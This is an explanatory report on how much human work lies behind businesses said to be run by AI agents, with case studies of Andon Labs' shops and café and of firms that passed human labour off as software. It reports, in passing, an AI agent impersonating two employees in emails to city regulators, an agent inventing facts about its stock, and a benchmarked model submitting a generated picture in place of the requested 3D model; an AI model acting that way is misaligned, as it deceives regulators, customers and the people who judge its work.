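# Measuring how much human input lies behind businesses said to be run by AI

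## What is claimed when a business is said to run itself

An AI-run business is a venture whose operators say that an AI agent makes most of its business decisions. The operators are the people or company that set up the agent, own the venture and usually report on its performance. The label now covers office snack shops, boutiques, cafés and software firms. Some are research projects, and others are meant to make money. All of them rely on human input somewhere, meaning any human work or decision that the results depend on, from signing the lease to choosing which results to publish. The amount varies between ventures, and public descriptions seldom make it clear.

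Descriptions of AI-run businesses tend to be sweeping. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, the founders explain that they signed the lease and gave the agent its instructions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that Andon Labs, the company behind that shop, runs its stores and cafés with no human "decision-makers" but employs the people who do the physical work. Both statements can be true, so readers can get the wrong impression without anyone having lied.

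The management scholars Bohnsack and de Wet (2025) make a more careful claim in *AI is the Strategy*. They describe "autonomous business models", in which AI agents carry out a firm's core work while its owners still set the goals and limits. Their main case is Swan AI, an Israeli start-up that sells automated sales agents. In March 2025 its chief executive announced that the three founders aimed to reach $30 million in annual recurring revenue without hiring anyone else. Bohnsack and de Wet did not count the people involved, and write only that the firm "likely" operates with a tiny team.

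### How a language model comes to run a shop

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops until it receives another prompt. It has no bank account and no record of past sales. An AI agent is a model joined to a harness, the software around the model, which consists of prompts, tools, memory, schedules and rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent the same way and describes the harness as a loop that takes the model through reasoning, acting and observing, so that nobody has to guide each step. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its records, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. People choose much of what goes into the harness, so some of what looks like the agent's own behavior may come from rules that a person wrote beforehand.

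To run a business, an agent needs a goal, some money, tools, a memory and a schedule. The goal and the money can be simple. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners of Andon Labs' boutique gave the agent $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit.

The other parts are easiest to see in the small shop that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set up with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office in 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could search the web, write to a supplier, ask for physical help, talk with customers over the chat program Slack and change prices. It also kept notes on the shop's balance and expected cash flow, because the full history of the business would have been too long for it to take in at once.

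One employee asked the shop in Anthropic's office to stock Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, and the agent quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. In a system of this kind, the harness adds such a message to the standing instructions and saved notes, and sends it all to the model. The model replies with a request for a web search, in a format the harness can recognise. The harness runs the search and returns the results, and the model replies with an order or a price. The harness carries that out, and a note goes into the file. Nobody has to type anything between the employee's request and the order. The loop then waits for the next message or the next scheduled start.

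### Four claims in one phrase

"It runs itself" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Saying that a business runs itself can mean that the AI made the decisions, such as which stock, prices, suppliers or staff to choose. It can also mean that the AI did the work, which is a much larger claim for any business that handles goods. In Anthropic's office shop, the agent chose the products, but Andon Labs' employees filled the fridge and played the part of the wholesaler, so people did nearly all the physical handling.

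The claim that a business runs itself can mean that it is designed so that no person could step in, which depends on who holds the passwords, the pause button and the authority over the bank account. This is probably false of almost every lawful business, since some person or company owns the account, and few operators would want it to be true. The claim can also mean that no person did step in during some stated period. The operator usually owns the records needed to check this.

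Fennel Prints is an invented poster shop whose AI agent picks the designs, sets the prices, buys the advertising and answers the mail. The owner's brother prints the posters and takes them to the post office. The owner can pause the agent from her phone. She never does so in May, but she does twice in June, once to refund forty people whom the agent had charged double. The AI therefore made the decisions, at least in May, but it did not do all the work. The owner could have stepped in on any day, though she did so only in June. If she writes that AI ran her shop for a month and she never touched it, she can defend the claim, but most readers will not realize that a person printed and mailed the posters.

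### Autonomy, agency and competence

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish autonomy from agency, two terms that earlier writers often used interchangeably. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A software agent's agency depends largely on its tools, such as whether it can spend money, send mail or hire. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator has low agency, but its autonomy is high if it runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent that has many tools but often stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

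An agent's capability is distinct from its autonomy. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, while a mediocre one can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined. Competence, meaning how well the agent does the job, therefore needs its own measure.

The definition of autonomy is hard to apply to a business for two reasons. First, it concerns an agent's design, so it covers whether a person could step in more than whether one did. Feng and colleagues reserve the top of their five-level scale for agents that leave the user only an emergency off-switch. But an agent that is allowed to call for help and meets no obstacle all month leaves the same record as one that nobody could have helped. Second, the definition covers only the involvement of the user, whom they define as whoever makes the initial request. The brother at Fennel Prints is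 not a user, so his involvement would not count. For a venture, autonomy has to mean the extent to which the agent works without any human involvement.

A fair objection to counting the brother is that a human shopkeeper who hires a baker is still running the shop, and an agent that finds, hires and pays a printer out of the shop's takings has arguably shown more agency by doing so. That seems right about decisions. Labour that the agent commissions and the business pays for counts against the claim that "the AI did the work", but hardly at all against the claim that "the AI made the decisions". Labour that the operator supplies free, or unasked, is different, because the results then depend on help that the agent neither arranged nor paid for.

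Profit does not show how much human input a business had. The agent running Anthropic's office shop had a fair amount of autonomy over prices and stock, and the shop lost money, with much of the loss coming from the agent's own choices. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discount codes and gave some goods away. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire such an agent to run a vending business. Fennel Prints, by contrast, could make a healthy profit every month because its owner catches the double charges before customers notice. A loss that an operator lets stand may be weak evidence that nobody stepped in, but a business can also lose money when people do step in.

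### Where people come in

Human input can enter an AI-run business at six places.

- Set-up: someone forms the company, opens the bank account, picks the model and builds the harness.
- Instructions: people write the agent's goal and rules, and may rewrite them when they dislike what it does.
- Approval: the agent may have to wait while a person accepts, edits or rejects a purchase, a hire or a message.
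- Physical and legal execution: people stock the shelves, and a person or a registered company signs the lease and answers to the tax office.
- Rescue: someone repairs or reverses a mistake that the agent has already made, as the owner of Fennel Prints did with her forty refunds.
- Reporting: people choose which results, and which months, the public hears about.

### Why the amount matters

Investors have the clearest reason to care whether a business runs itself. Bohnsack and de Wet expect a firm like Swan AI to spend mainly on computing and development, and to need few new staff as it takes on more clients. Investors who pay for that cost structure hold shares that are worth less if people are quietly doing the work, because the wage bill then grows with sales. Customers may also want to know who reads their messages and who can correct a wrong order. AI researchers want to measure how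 long an agent can work without help. Anthropic said it opened its shop partly because the economic usefulness of models is limited by how long they can work without a person intervening.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch raised a larger worry in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story of a "production web", competition pushes companies to automate their management and then their other staff, until they trade mostly with one another, need nothing from companies outside the web and are too entrenched for people to stop. If something like this is coming, small businesses that really operate without people would be among the early evidence, and counting businesses that people secretly prop up would make it seem closer than it is.

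Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to start earning revenue is about as risky as one that needs none. So a useful measurement has to record what the human input does as well as whether there is any.

### What agents can do at the end of 2026

How believable a claim of autonomy is depends partly on what AI agents can do, which has changed quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a good gauge of their abilities. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them through freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken a person about 29 hours on average. The researchers gave AI agents the same briefs and files, and human evaluators compared each result with the professional's. The main measure, the automation rate,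 is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, lists that model at 41.3%, about twice the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

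These scores are for agents, which include both the model and its harness. For its July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until the work passed its review or the budget ran out, which improved the results. A business with a poorer harness would get worse results from the same model.

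The index also leaves out much of a shop's daily work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labour, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to show. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, add that each task arrives as a single fixed prompt, with everything necessary supplied and no company policy or strategy to consider. They conclude that even high scores would not imply that AI could take over whole jobs. The top score was 4% when they wrote, but their argument depends on how the tasks are built, which has not changed. A person supplies the brief for every project in the index and judges the result, but deciding what the brief should be is a large part of the work in a business.

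So an operator who says today that an agent designed the website and made the product pictures is more likely to be telling the truth than one who said it in 2025. The score still cannot show what happened at that operator's venture. A person may approve every payment even when the agent is capable, because the operator chooses how much to check, and the finished product may reveal very little about how it was made. In one of the Center for AI Safety's July examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was supposed to provide a picture of its 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. It delivered a convincing picture from an image generator instead, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

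## Listing where people enter the business

The first step in checking a claim of autonomy is to list each point at which a person did something the business depended on, who did it, and how outsiders know about it. The list has a row for each of the six places where people come in, from set-up to reporting. Making it requires no special access, because operators, reporters and shop staff have already made most of the material public, though rarely all in one place.

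Andon Labs' ventures suit a first attempt, because more is public about them than about most AI-run businesses. The company has about ten employees. Its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backed it, is titled *Andon Labs* and describes the business as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Andon Labs began with Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending business, and moved on to real ventures: the shop in Anthropic's office, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

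Much of the trouble in an inventory comes from verbs that cover several tasks. "The agent hired the staff" covers writing an advertisement, posting it, sorting the replies, interviewing, choosing, signing a contract and paying wages, and a person may have done any of these. A Hacker News commenter discussing the café imagined a person who asks a model for a job advertisement, posts it, gathers forty applicants and asks the model which one to take. An operator could call that an AI hiring someone. The person compiling the inventory should split each verb into its separate tasks before crediting anyone with the work.

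Readers can also easily enter "none" where nobody has said anything. Suppose the owner of Fennel Prints, the invented poster shop, publishes an account of June that covers designs and prices but leaves out the refunds. The rescue row for June is then blank, and a reader who fills it with a zero is making a mistake, because the owner never said there were no rescues.

### The office shop

The first phase of Anthropic's office shop lasted about a month in 2025. *Project Vend* reprints part of the agent's instructions, which makes the human input in them unusually easy to list. The prompt described the agent as the owner of a vending machine who buys popular products from wholesalers and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It also gave the machine's capacity, about ten products per slot, and included advice against ordering much more than that. So people had settled the type of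 business, the supply route and the rough size of an order before the agent did anything.

According to the prompt, Andon Labs' staff would restock and inspect the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. The agent had an email tool for reaching them and the wholesalers, but the tool could not send real email. The agent did not know that its wholesaler was Andon Labs, where someone had to turn each order into actual goods. That person could have noticed an absurd order, but Anthropic does not report whether anyone ever held one back, so the approval row stays blank for this phase.

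Anthropic openly described the arrangement to readers, so this labour was hidden only from the agent.

The customers, who were Anthropic employees, are harder to classify because some of them improved the business. One suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, and the agent then announced a "Custom Concierge" service. Another questioned why the shop offered an employee discount when nearly all its customers were employees. The agent announced a plan to drop its discount codes but was offering them again within days. A workable rule is to exclude what customers do in any shop, such as buying, haggling and complaining, and to count any knowledge or labour that the business would otherwise have had to possess or buy. The pre-order idea is borderline under that rule.

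A clearer case comes from the second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up describes (December 2025). An employee offered to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. This free legal advice belongs in the rescue row.

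In this phase Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. It let the agent browse suppliers' websites but gave it no means of payment, so that it would need a person's approval for every purchase.

The shop also acquired a chief executive, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions required its approval. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and granted about eight times as many. None of these approvals counts as human input. An outsider who found "requires CEO approval" in the shop's messages could easily mistake it for a human check, so an inventory has to establish whether each approver is human. The difference also matters in practice. Anthropic observed that Cash shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, since both ran on the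 same underlying model.

The shop's finances improved, and weeks with a loss became rare. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash became chief executive, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic suspected that the business made money in spite of Cash. Anthropic gave more credit to a rule that people had written into the prompts, which required the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Andon Labs also bought a laser etching machine, after which engraved metal cubes became much easier to sell at a profit. A review of the agent's prices alone would miss both the rule and the machine.

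People also had to take back control of the company after a vote on the chief executive's name. One employee, Mihir, proposed "Big Dawg", and a second persuaded the shopkeeping agent, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for it. The second employee then asked to change the name to "Big Mihir", and the agent announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The project's overseers gave the post to Seymour Cash, which they had already chosen for it.

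Anthropic concluded that its agents "still needed a great deal of human support", partly with deliveries and shelves and partly to get them out of trouble with customers. It did not report how many hours people worked or how many times they intervened. In the acknowledgements, which are more specific than the text about who helped, Anthropic thanks two employees for keeping the fridges stocked in their own offices and two others for sales advice. Acknowledgements, footnotes and photo captions are good places to look for people who do not appear in the main story.

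### The San Francisco boutique

Andon Market opened in April 2026 under an agent named Luna. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, puts the rent on the three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Andon Labs' founders, Petersson and Backlund, put the $100,000 budget in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card. Luna then found painters and contractors, advertised for staff and interviewed the applicants.

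The founders also made at least one retail decision, which was to have no price tags in the shop. They acknowledged that this was to make customers talk to Luna. Anyone who wanted to know what a mug cost had to pick up a telephone receiver attached to an iPad. This decision counts as human input into the business because how a shop shows its prices affects what it sells.

Accounts differ on the number of staff. Fortune (2026) reports two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs on guaranteed pay. The New York Times report lists three, one at $24 an hour and two at $22. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves. In April Luna muddled their schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. The closure is modest evidence that Andon Labs was letting mistakes stand, since one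 of its own people could presumably have opened the shop.

Public statements about approvals conflict. Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* quotes Petersson telling USA Today that Luna "has full autonomy" apart from the lease, which people had to sign. The article's next sentence reports that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. Other outlets reported only the claim of autonomy. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Luna had authority over every meaningful decision about the store.

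*On Running a Real Business*, posted on Andon Market's website in Luna's name 13 days after the shop opened, responds to readers who had asked for logs of human and AI decisions. It contains no logs, but it gives examples of decisions made without prior human approval, namely orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, consignment deals with artists and changes to the staff schedule. These examples are compatible with a rule that significant purchases need approval, if the seafood orders were below the limit. The post also mentions a "Board", presumably people at Andon Labs, to whom Luna refers broken tools and doubts about strategy.

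The post is poor evidence, though, because the agent's statements about the shop have been wrong before. Moneywise reports that Luna explained to NBC News why it stocked a particular brand of tea, then emailed a few minutes later to admit that the shop sold no tea.

### One dismissal, step by step

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had fired a human employee for the first time. The company was frank about its own part, and several outlets reported the details, so the firing is a good example to examine step by step.

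1. Luna wrote an employee handbook. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could end in dismissal.
2. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no contractual step. It had lost track of its own policy.
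3. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and then to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit", as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports.
4. Luna proposed a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and accepted it.
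6. A person broke the news. Luna had advised that a conversation would be best, as Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) found.

Luna contributed the policy and the recommendation. People chose the moment, asked a rather leading question, reviewed the answer and carried it out, and Andon Labs was the legal employer throughout. Petersson said that a human manager would have dismissed the worker much earlier, so without the reminder the worker would probably have stayed on for some time. The outcome therefore depended on human input. This event belongs in the instructions, approval, execution and rescue rows of the inventory, and its announcement belongs in the reporting row.

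The same reports differ on which model Luna ran on. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8, while Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model the New York Times had reported in April. A photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) on December 2 shows the name Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen. People therefore replaced the model at least once in eight months. A reader who compares Luna's judgment in April with its judgment in December may be comparing two models.

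The shop had made sales but no profit by mid-August, according to Stan. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast, and Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reported losses but contented staff. The screen in KQED's photograph also shows $26,247.21 without a label, which could be a balance, a sales total or something else. A loss-making shop stays open only because somebody keeps deciding to let it, and that decision is human input too. The founders told Observer, in *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), that they had no plans for a chain and wanted to learn how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold. Owners who wanted their money back might have closed the shop by now.

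### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs' café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that Mona secured permits, designed the menu, found suppliers, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire.

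Most of what is known about the baristas' work comes from funny stories. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week's stock, which included 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff explained that they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the odder purchases.

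The baristas do two kinds of work in these stories. They tell the agent that there is no stove, a fact that people could have put in its instructions. Their refusal to put eggs in the oven is a safety decision that may have prevented an injury at the café. Payroll records would list both as making coffee, so an inventory based on job titles would miss the common sense that baristas supply to the buyer. It has to be based on what workers do.

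The café took 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. By early May sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. If such a café is still open months later, it is worth checking whether sales have covered its costs or a person has added money to the account.

### Acts that need a legal person

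Some human roles appear in every inventory because an AI agent is not a legal person. It cannot be the tenant under a lease, own a bank account, employ anyone or answer a lawsuit. A human or a company has to do these things, and a company acts through human officers. An old version of Andon Market's homepage called the shop San Francisco's first "AI-owned boutique" and carried a motto signed "Luna, Owner", but Luna owns nothing. The café's site instead names a Swedish company, Vectorview AB, as the operator, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*.

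Every lawful business requires these acts, so they do little to distinguish one AI-run business from another. A signature takes a minute and is weak evidence of who made the later decisions, but the choice behind it can matter much more. In Stockholm the premises came first, and the agent then received the lease and some capital, according to an interview with the company in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* In San Francisco, too, the founders signed before Luna took over. The site determines a shop or café's rent and much of its passing trade, and people seem to have chosen it in both cases.

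A signature also shows who carries the risk. Three years at $7,500 a month comes to $270,000, or 2.7 times Luna's budget. If the shop fails, whoever signed owes the remaining payments, and so has a strong reason to monitor the agent.

An inventory can also overstate human input by attributing software's work to people. PYMNTS reports that the café's agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Anyone working only from the city's files would have credited those employees with emails they never wrote. A person's name on a document shows, at most, who is formally responsible for it.

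### The filled-in inventory

The table sets out the four cases. "Not reported" means that the accounts cited above do not give the information, so something may still have happened.

| Place of human input | Office shop, phase one | Office shop, phase two | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Anthropic and Andon Labs chose the model, built the harness and supplied the opening balance | They added newer models, more tools, two more agents and new sites | Founders signed the lease, funded the account and handed over a card | People found the premises and supplied the capital |
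| Instructions | People wrote the prompt, part of which is public; changes during the month not reported | People revised prompts and procedures throughout; dates not reported | Founders set the profit goal and left out price tags; people changed the model; full prompt not reported | People set the profit goal; prompt and changes not reported |
| Approval | Not reported, though every order went through Andon Labs | A person had to agree to every purchase; refusals not reported | Staff approve significant purchases and reviewed the dismissal; spending limit and refusals not reported | Not reported |
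| Physical and legal execution | Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and supplied the goods | People delivered goods, filled fridges and engraved cubes | Two or three attendants run the floor; Andon Labs employs them | Baristas make and serve the coffee; Vectorview AB is the operating company |
| Rescue | Customers and Andon Labs' staff corrected errors in conversation; number not reported | Overseers removed the imposter chief executive; an employee stopped an illegal contract; number not reported | Andon Labs prompted the overdue staff review; number of rescues not reported | Baristas caught the egg plan; number of rescues not reported |
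| Reporting | Anthropic chose what to publish; full logs not reported | Anthropic chose what to publish; full logs not reported | Andon Labs chose what to announce; full logs not reported | Andon Labs supplied most of the published stories; full logs not reported |

The physical execution row is the most complete, because any visitor can see a barista and a reporter can ask what she earns. The approval and rescue rows have the most gaps, though they bear most directly on whether an AI made the decisions. Outsiders can't see an approval, so they hear about one when the operator mentions it or when a rescue makes a good story. Besides the eggs and the imposter chief executive, there were probably a larger number of routine corrections that went unreported, but we can't estimate how many from the table.

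Andon Labs probably has much of the missing information. Its founders told Observer that they were monitoring every interaction and analysing the traces, the step-by-step records that an agent's software produces. If so, the company could fill in much of the approval and rescue rows from its own files. An outsider might start by asking for the spending limit, the number of purchases that people refused or altered, and a dated list of changes to the model and the prompt.

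Wages are another gap. The opening hours on Andon Market's old homepage add up to 56 a week. With one attendant at $22 an hour, wages come to about $5,300 a month, and rent brings the total to roughly $12,800. At that rate, $100,000 lasts less than eight months, even without buying any stock, unless sales make up the difference. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the rent and wages come out of Luna's budget or Andon Labs pays them separately. If Andon Labs pays, the shop depends on a subsidy that the agent neither earned nor arranged, and its profit and loss figures cover only part of the business.

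### "Decision-makers" and bodies

When people point to the staff in Andon Labs' shops, Petersson replies that there are no human "decision-makers", which, as Fortune notes, does not mean that no humans work there. The distinction is sound, since stocking a shelf is different from choosing what to stock, and the company has never hidden that it employs attendants and baristas.

The purchase approvals weaken the claim of "no human decision-makers", because anyone who can refuse a purchase shares in the decision to make it. Andon Labs could answer that a shop manager in an ordinary chain also needs head office's consent above some limit, and that people still say the manager runs the shop. That is a reasonable defence of "Luna manages the shop", but not of "no human decision-makers", because the people at head office who give that consent are making decisions too.

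How much the approvals matter depends on the spending limit above which they are required. If it is $5,000, Luna can place nearly every order for prints and granola bars without approval, and people review little besides major fittings. If it is $50, they review almost every wholesale order. In the second phase of the office shop, a person had to approve every purchase, so the shop clearly had human decision-makers, and Anthropic did not claim otherwise.

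Andon Labs may have relaxed the rule between Moneywise's article, which describes a newly opened shop, and Fortune's, which dates from June. But in August people asked about the late worker, pressed the question after a first answer and reviewed the result, so people still took part in at least one important decision two months after Petersson's statement appeared.

The narrower claim that Luna makes most of the day-to-day choices at Andon Market, including stock, prices and schedules, still appears to hold. People decide on the site, the model, the larger purchases and whether the shop stays open. Even this division of decisions is uncertain for the café, because the published accounts give no information about who approves Mona's spending.

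## Finding workers who are passed off as software

An inventory like the one above lists only people whom somebody has mentioned, so it misses hidden labour, meaning human work that an operator leads customers, investors or readers to mistake for the work of software. Customers can see that the baristas in Stockholm are people, but when a worker in another country types in an order, the customer sees the same screen as if software had done it.

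Much of what is known about detecting such workers comes from companies that predate today's agents. Three of them are Nate, a shopping app; Presto Automation, which sold a drive-through ordering system; and Amazon, with its checkout-free shops. A government agency has quoted internal messages from Nate and Presto, so readers can compare what outsiders saw with what happened inside. A fourth company, Builder.ai, is useful because its accusers seem to have got the central detail wrong.

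### Nate's automation rate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. Its app offered to buy goods from any online shop with a single tap, picking the size, filling in the address and card details and confirming the purchase. Nate told investors that the app could do this "without human intervention", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*.

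In February 2020 an employee of a prospective investor asked Saniger how often a person had to get involved. The *Complaint* (2025) in a civil suit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) quotes him as putting success at 93% to 97%, and above 99% on the sites that mattered most. He attached conditions, such as looking at "the automation piece only" and leaving out failed cards and out-of-stock goods. The SEC alleges that people, including overseas contractors, were completing virtually every order by hand at the time. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee told Saniger on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

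The investor's employee had also tried the app, and the purchase went through. This was weaker evidence than it looked because, according to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly.

In October 2021 a tropical storm hit the Philippines and orders piled up. CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI allegedly defrauded* reports, citing the indictment, that Nate then opened a second call centre in Romania and that Saniger had investors' orders put first. In June 2022 The Information, a technology news site, reported that workers had typed in a "significant portion" of the 2021 transactions, sometimes hours after the customer had pressed the button. Its sources were two people who knew the company's practices. Nate could not complete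 its next funding round and closed in January 2023. The SEC says Nate had raised over $42 million.

Prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. They allege that Nate's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that it used hundreds of contractors in the Philippines. They also say that he restricted access to the dashboard showing the rate and called the data a trade secret. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test* (2026), a June note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described the criminal and civil cases as in their early stages, with a conference in the criminal case set for November 5, 2026.

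The findings also depend on when the investigation takes place. According to the SEC, Nate began to complete a significant portion of orders without manual work in the autumn of 2021. It used bots, simple programs that work only on websites they have been trained on. Someone who investigated in 2022 would have found real automation, but much cruder than what Nate had advertised.

### Presto's order takers

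Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. It also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) explains how the original version of Presto's own technology worked. Software turned the customer's speech into text. Contractors in the Philippines, India and elsewhere read the text and entered every order, and software then spoke the confirmation to the customer. In a more advanced version, which Presto tried out at a few restaurants from June 2023, contractors still entered about 70% of orders.

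For its 95% figure, Presto counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in, not when contractors did. A restaurant owner might reasonably want that number to see how much time the staff save. But an analyst who covered the stock took it to mean intervention by anybody, and learned otherwise only from a filing in November 2023. Inside the company, an executive had warned in January 2023 that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". An outsider could have uncovered much of the problem by asking whose interventions Presto counted. Even by the narrow definition, the average Presto disclosed in December 2023 was 85%.

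Presto's use of a supplier made the human labour even harder to trace. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto's executives knew that people supported Hi Auto's system to some extent, but the SEC found that they did not know in detail how much. A company can therefore overstate its automation without knowing how much human labour its product involves.

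In the SEC's account, Presto itself revealed the order takers, rather than a customer or reporter, and it did so in stages after learning of the investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site workers entered and corrected orders. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed them, and in December it explained that the 70% applied only to the few test locations and that the figure elsewhere was 100%. PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (2025) still gave the November figure of "over 70%" in April of that year.

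The case ended in January 2025 with an order to stop violating securities law, which Presto accepted without admitting or denying the findings. There was no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability. The SEC said it had considered Presto's financial condition and cooperation.

### Just Walk Out and the 700 reviews

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to record what each shopper takes, so shoppers can leave without stopping at a till and get a receipt afterwards. In May 2023 The Information reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system as of mid-2022. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* gives the best-known figure from that reporting, about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50.

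The story attracted little attention until April 2024, when Amazon removed the system from its American grocery stores. It then spread online in a cruder form, in which people in India watched shoppers live and rang up their purchases. The Information objected that the viral version distorted its reporting, which had described people who labelled images and video to train the system and double-checked some transactions.

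Amazon denied that anyone watches live video to generate receipts, but a spokesperson quoted by Business Standard said that staff may validate "a small minority of shopping visits" when the software is not fully confident. In *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, Del Rey (2024) asked Dilip Kumar, the Amazon executive who helped to invent the system, about the 700 figure. Kumar said that it sounded high, but that staff had labelled a significant portion of the early transactions in large stores, after the fact, to train the software. He would not say what share of receipts people review.

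Amazon has not confirmed the figure of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, and it could be accurate without meaning what most readers took it to mean. The number of reviews per 1,000 sales also differs from the share of sales reviewed, because one large basket might need several reviews.

Labellers and checkers both supply human input, but only the checkers' work conflicts with a claim that software handled today's sales. If the labellers took a day off, the shop would charge its customers exactly as before, although the system would improve more slowly. Without the checkers, who settle doubtful receipts, some customers would get a wrong bill or none.

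An explanation of this kind proves little on its own, because companies with very different practices can give it. According to Quinn Emanuel, Saniger allegedly said after the 2022 article about Nate that the company used people only for payment risk, data labelling, training and "edge cases" in which the AI failed. Amazon's account is similar. The number that Kumar declined to give, and that Saniger allegedly kept off his employees' screens, would distinguish the two cases.

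The later history of the shops does not show how much human checking Just Walk Out relies on. Amazon announced in 2026 that it would close its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh stores, citing their economics, while Just Walk Out was running in more than 360 locations owned by other businesses. Those businesses evidently find the system useful, but it could be useful to them even if people do quite a lot of the checking.

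### Builder.ai and an accusation that went too far

Builder.ai, a London company that built apps for clients, advertised an AI assistant called Natasha. After it went bankrupt in 2025, a story spread that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India. MobyGeek's *Builder.ai Collapse Exposes Massive AI Fraud in Tech Industry* traces the story to a May 31 thread on the social network X. Headlines such as iHeart's *AI Company Turns Out To Be 700 Engineers And Not AI* (2025) followed within days.

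Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, talked to several people who had worked at Builder.ai. In *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, Orosz (2025) reports that the claim about the 700 engineers was untrue. The company had built a code generator on top of Claude and other language models. He adds that having hundreds of developers pretend to be an AI would have been silly in 2024, presumably because a model could already write a passable draft in seconds, faster than any engineer could.

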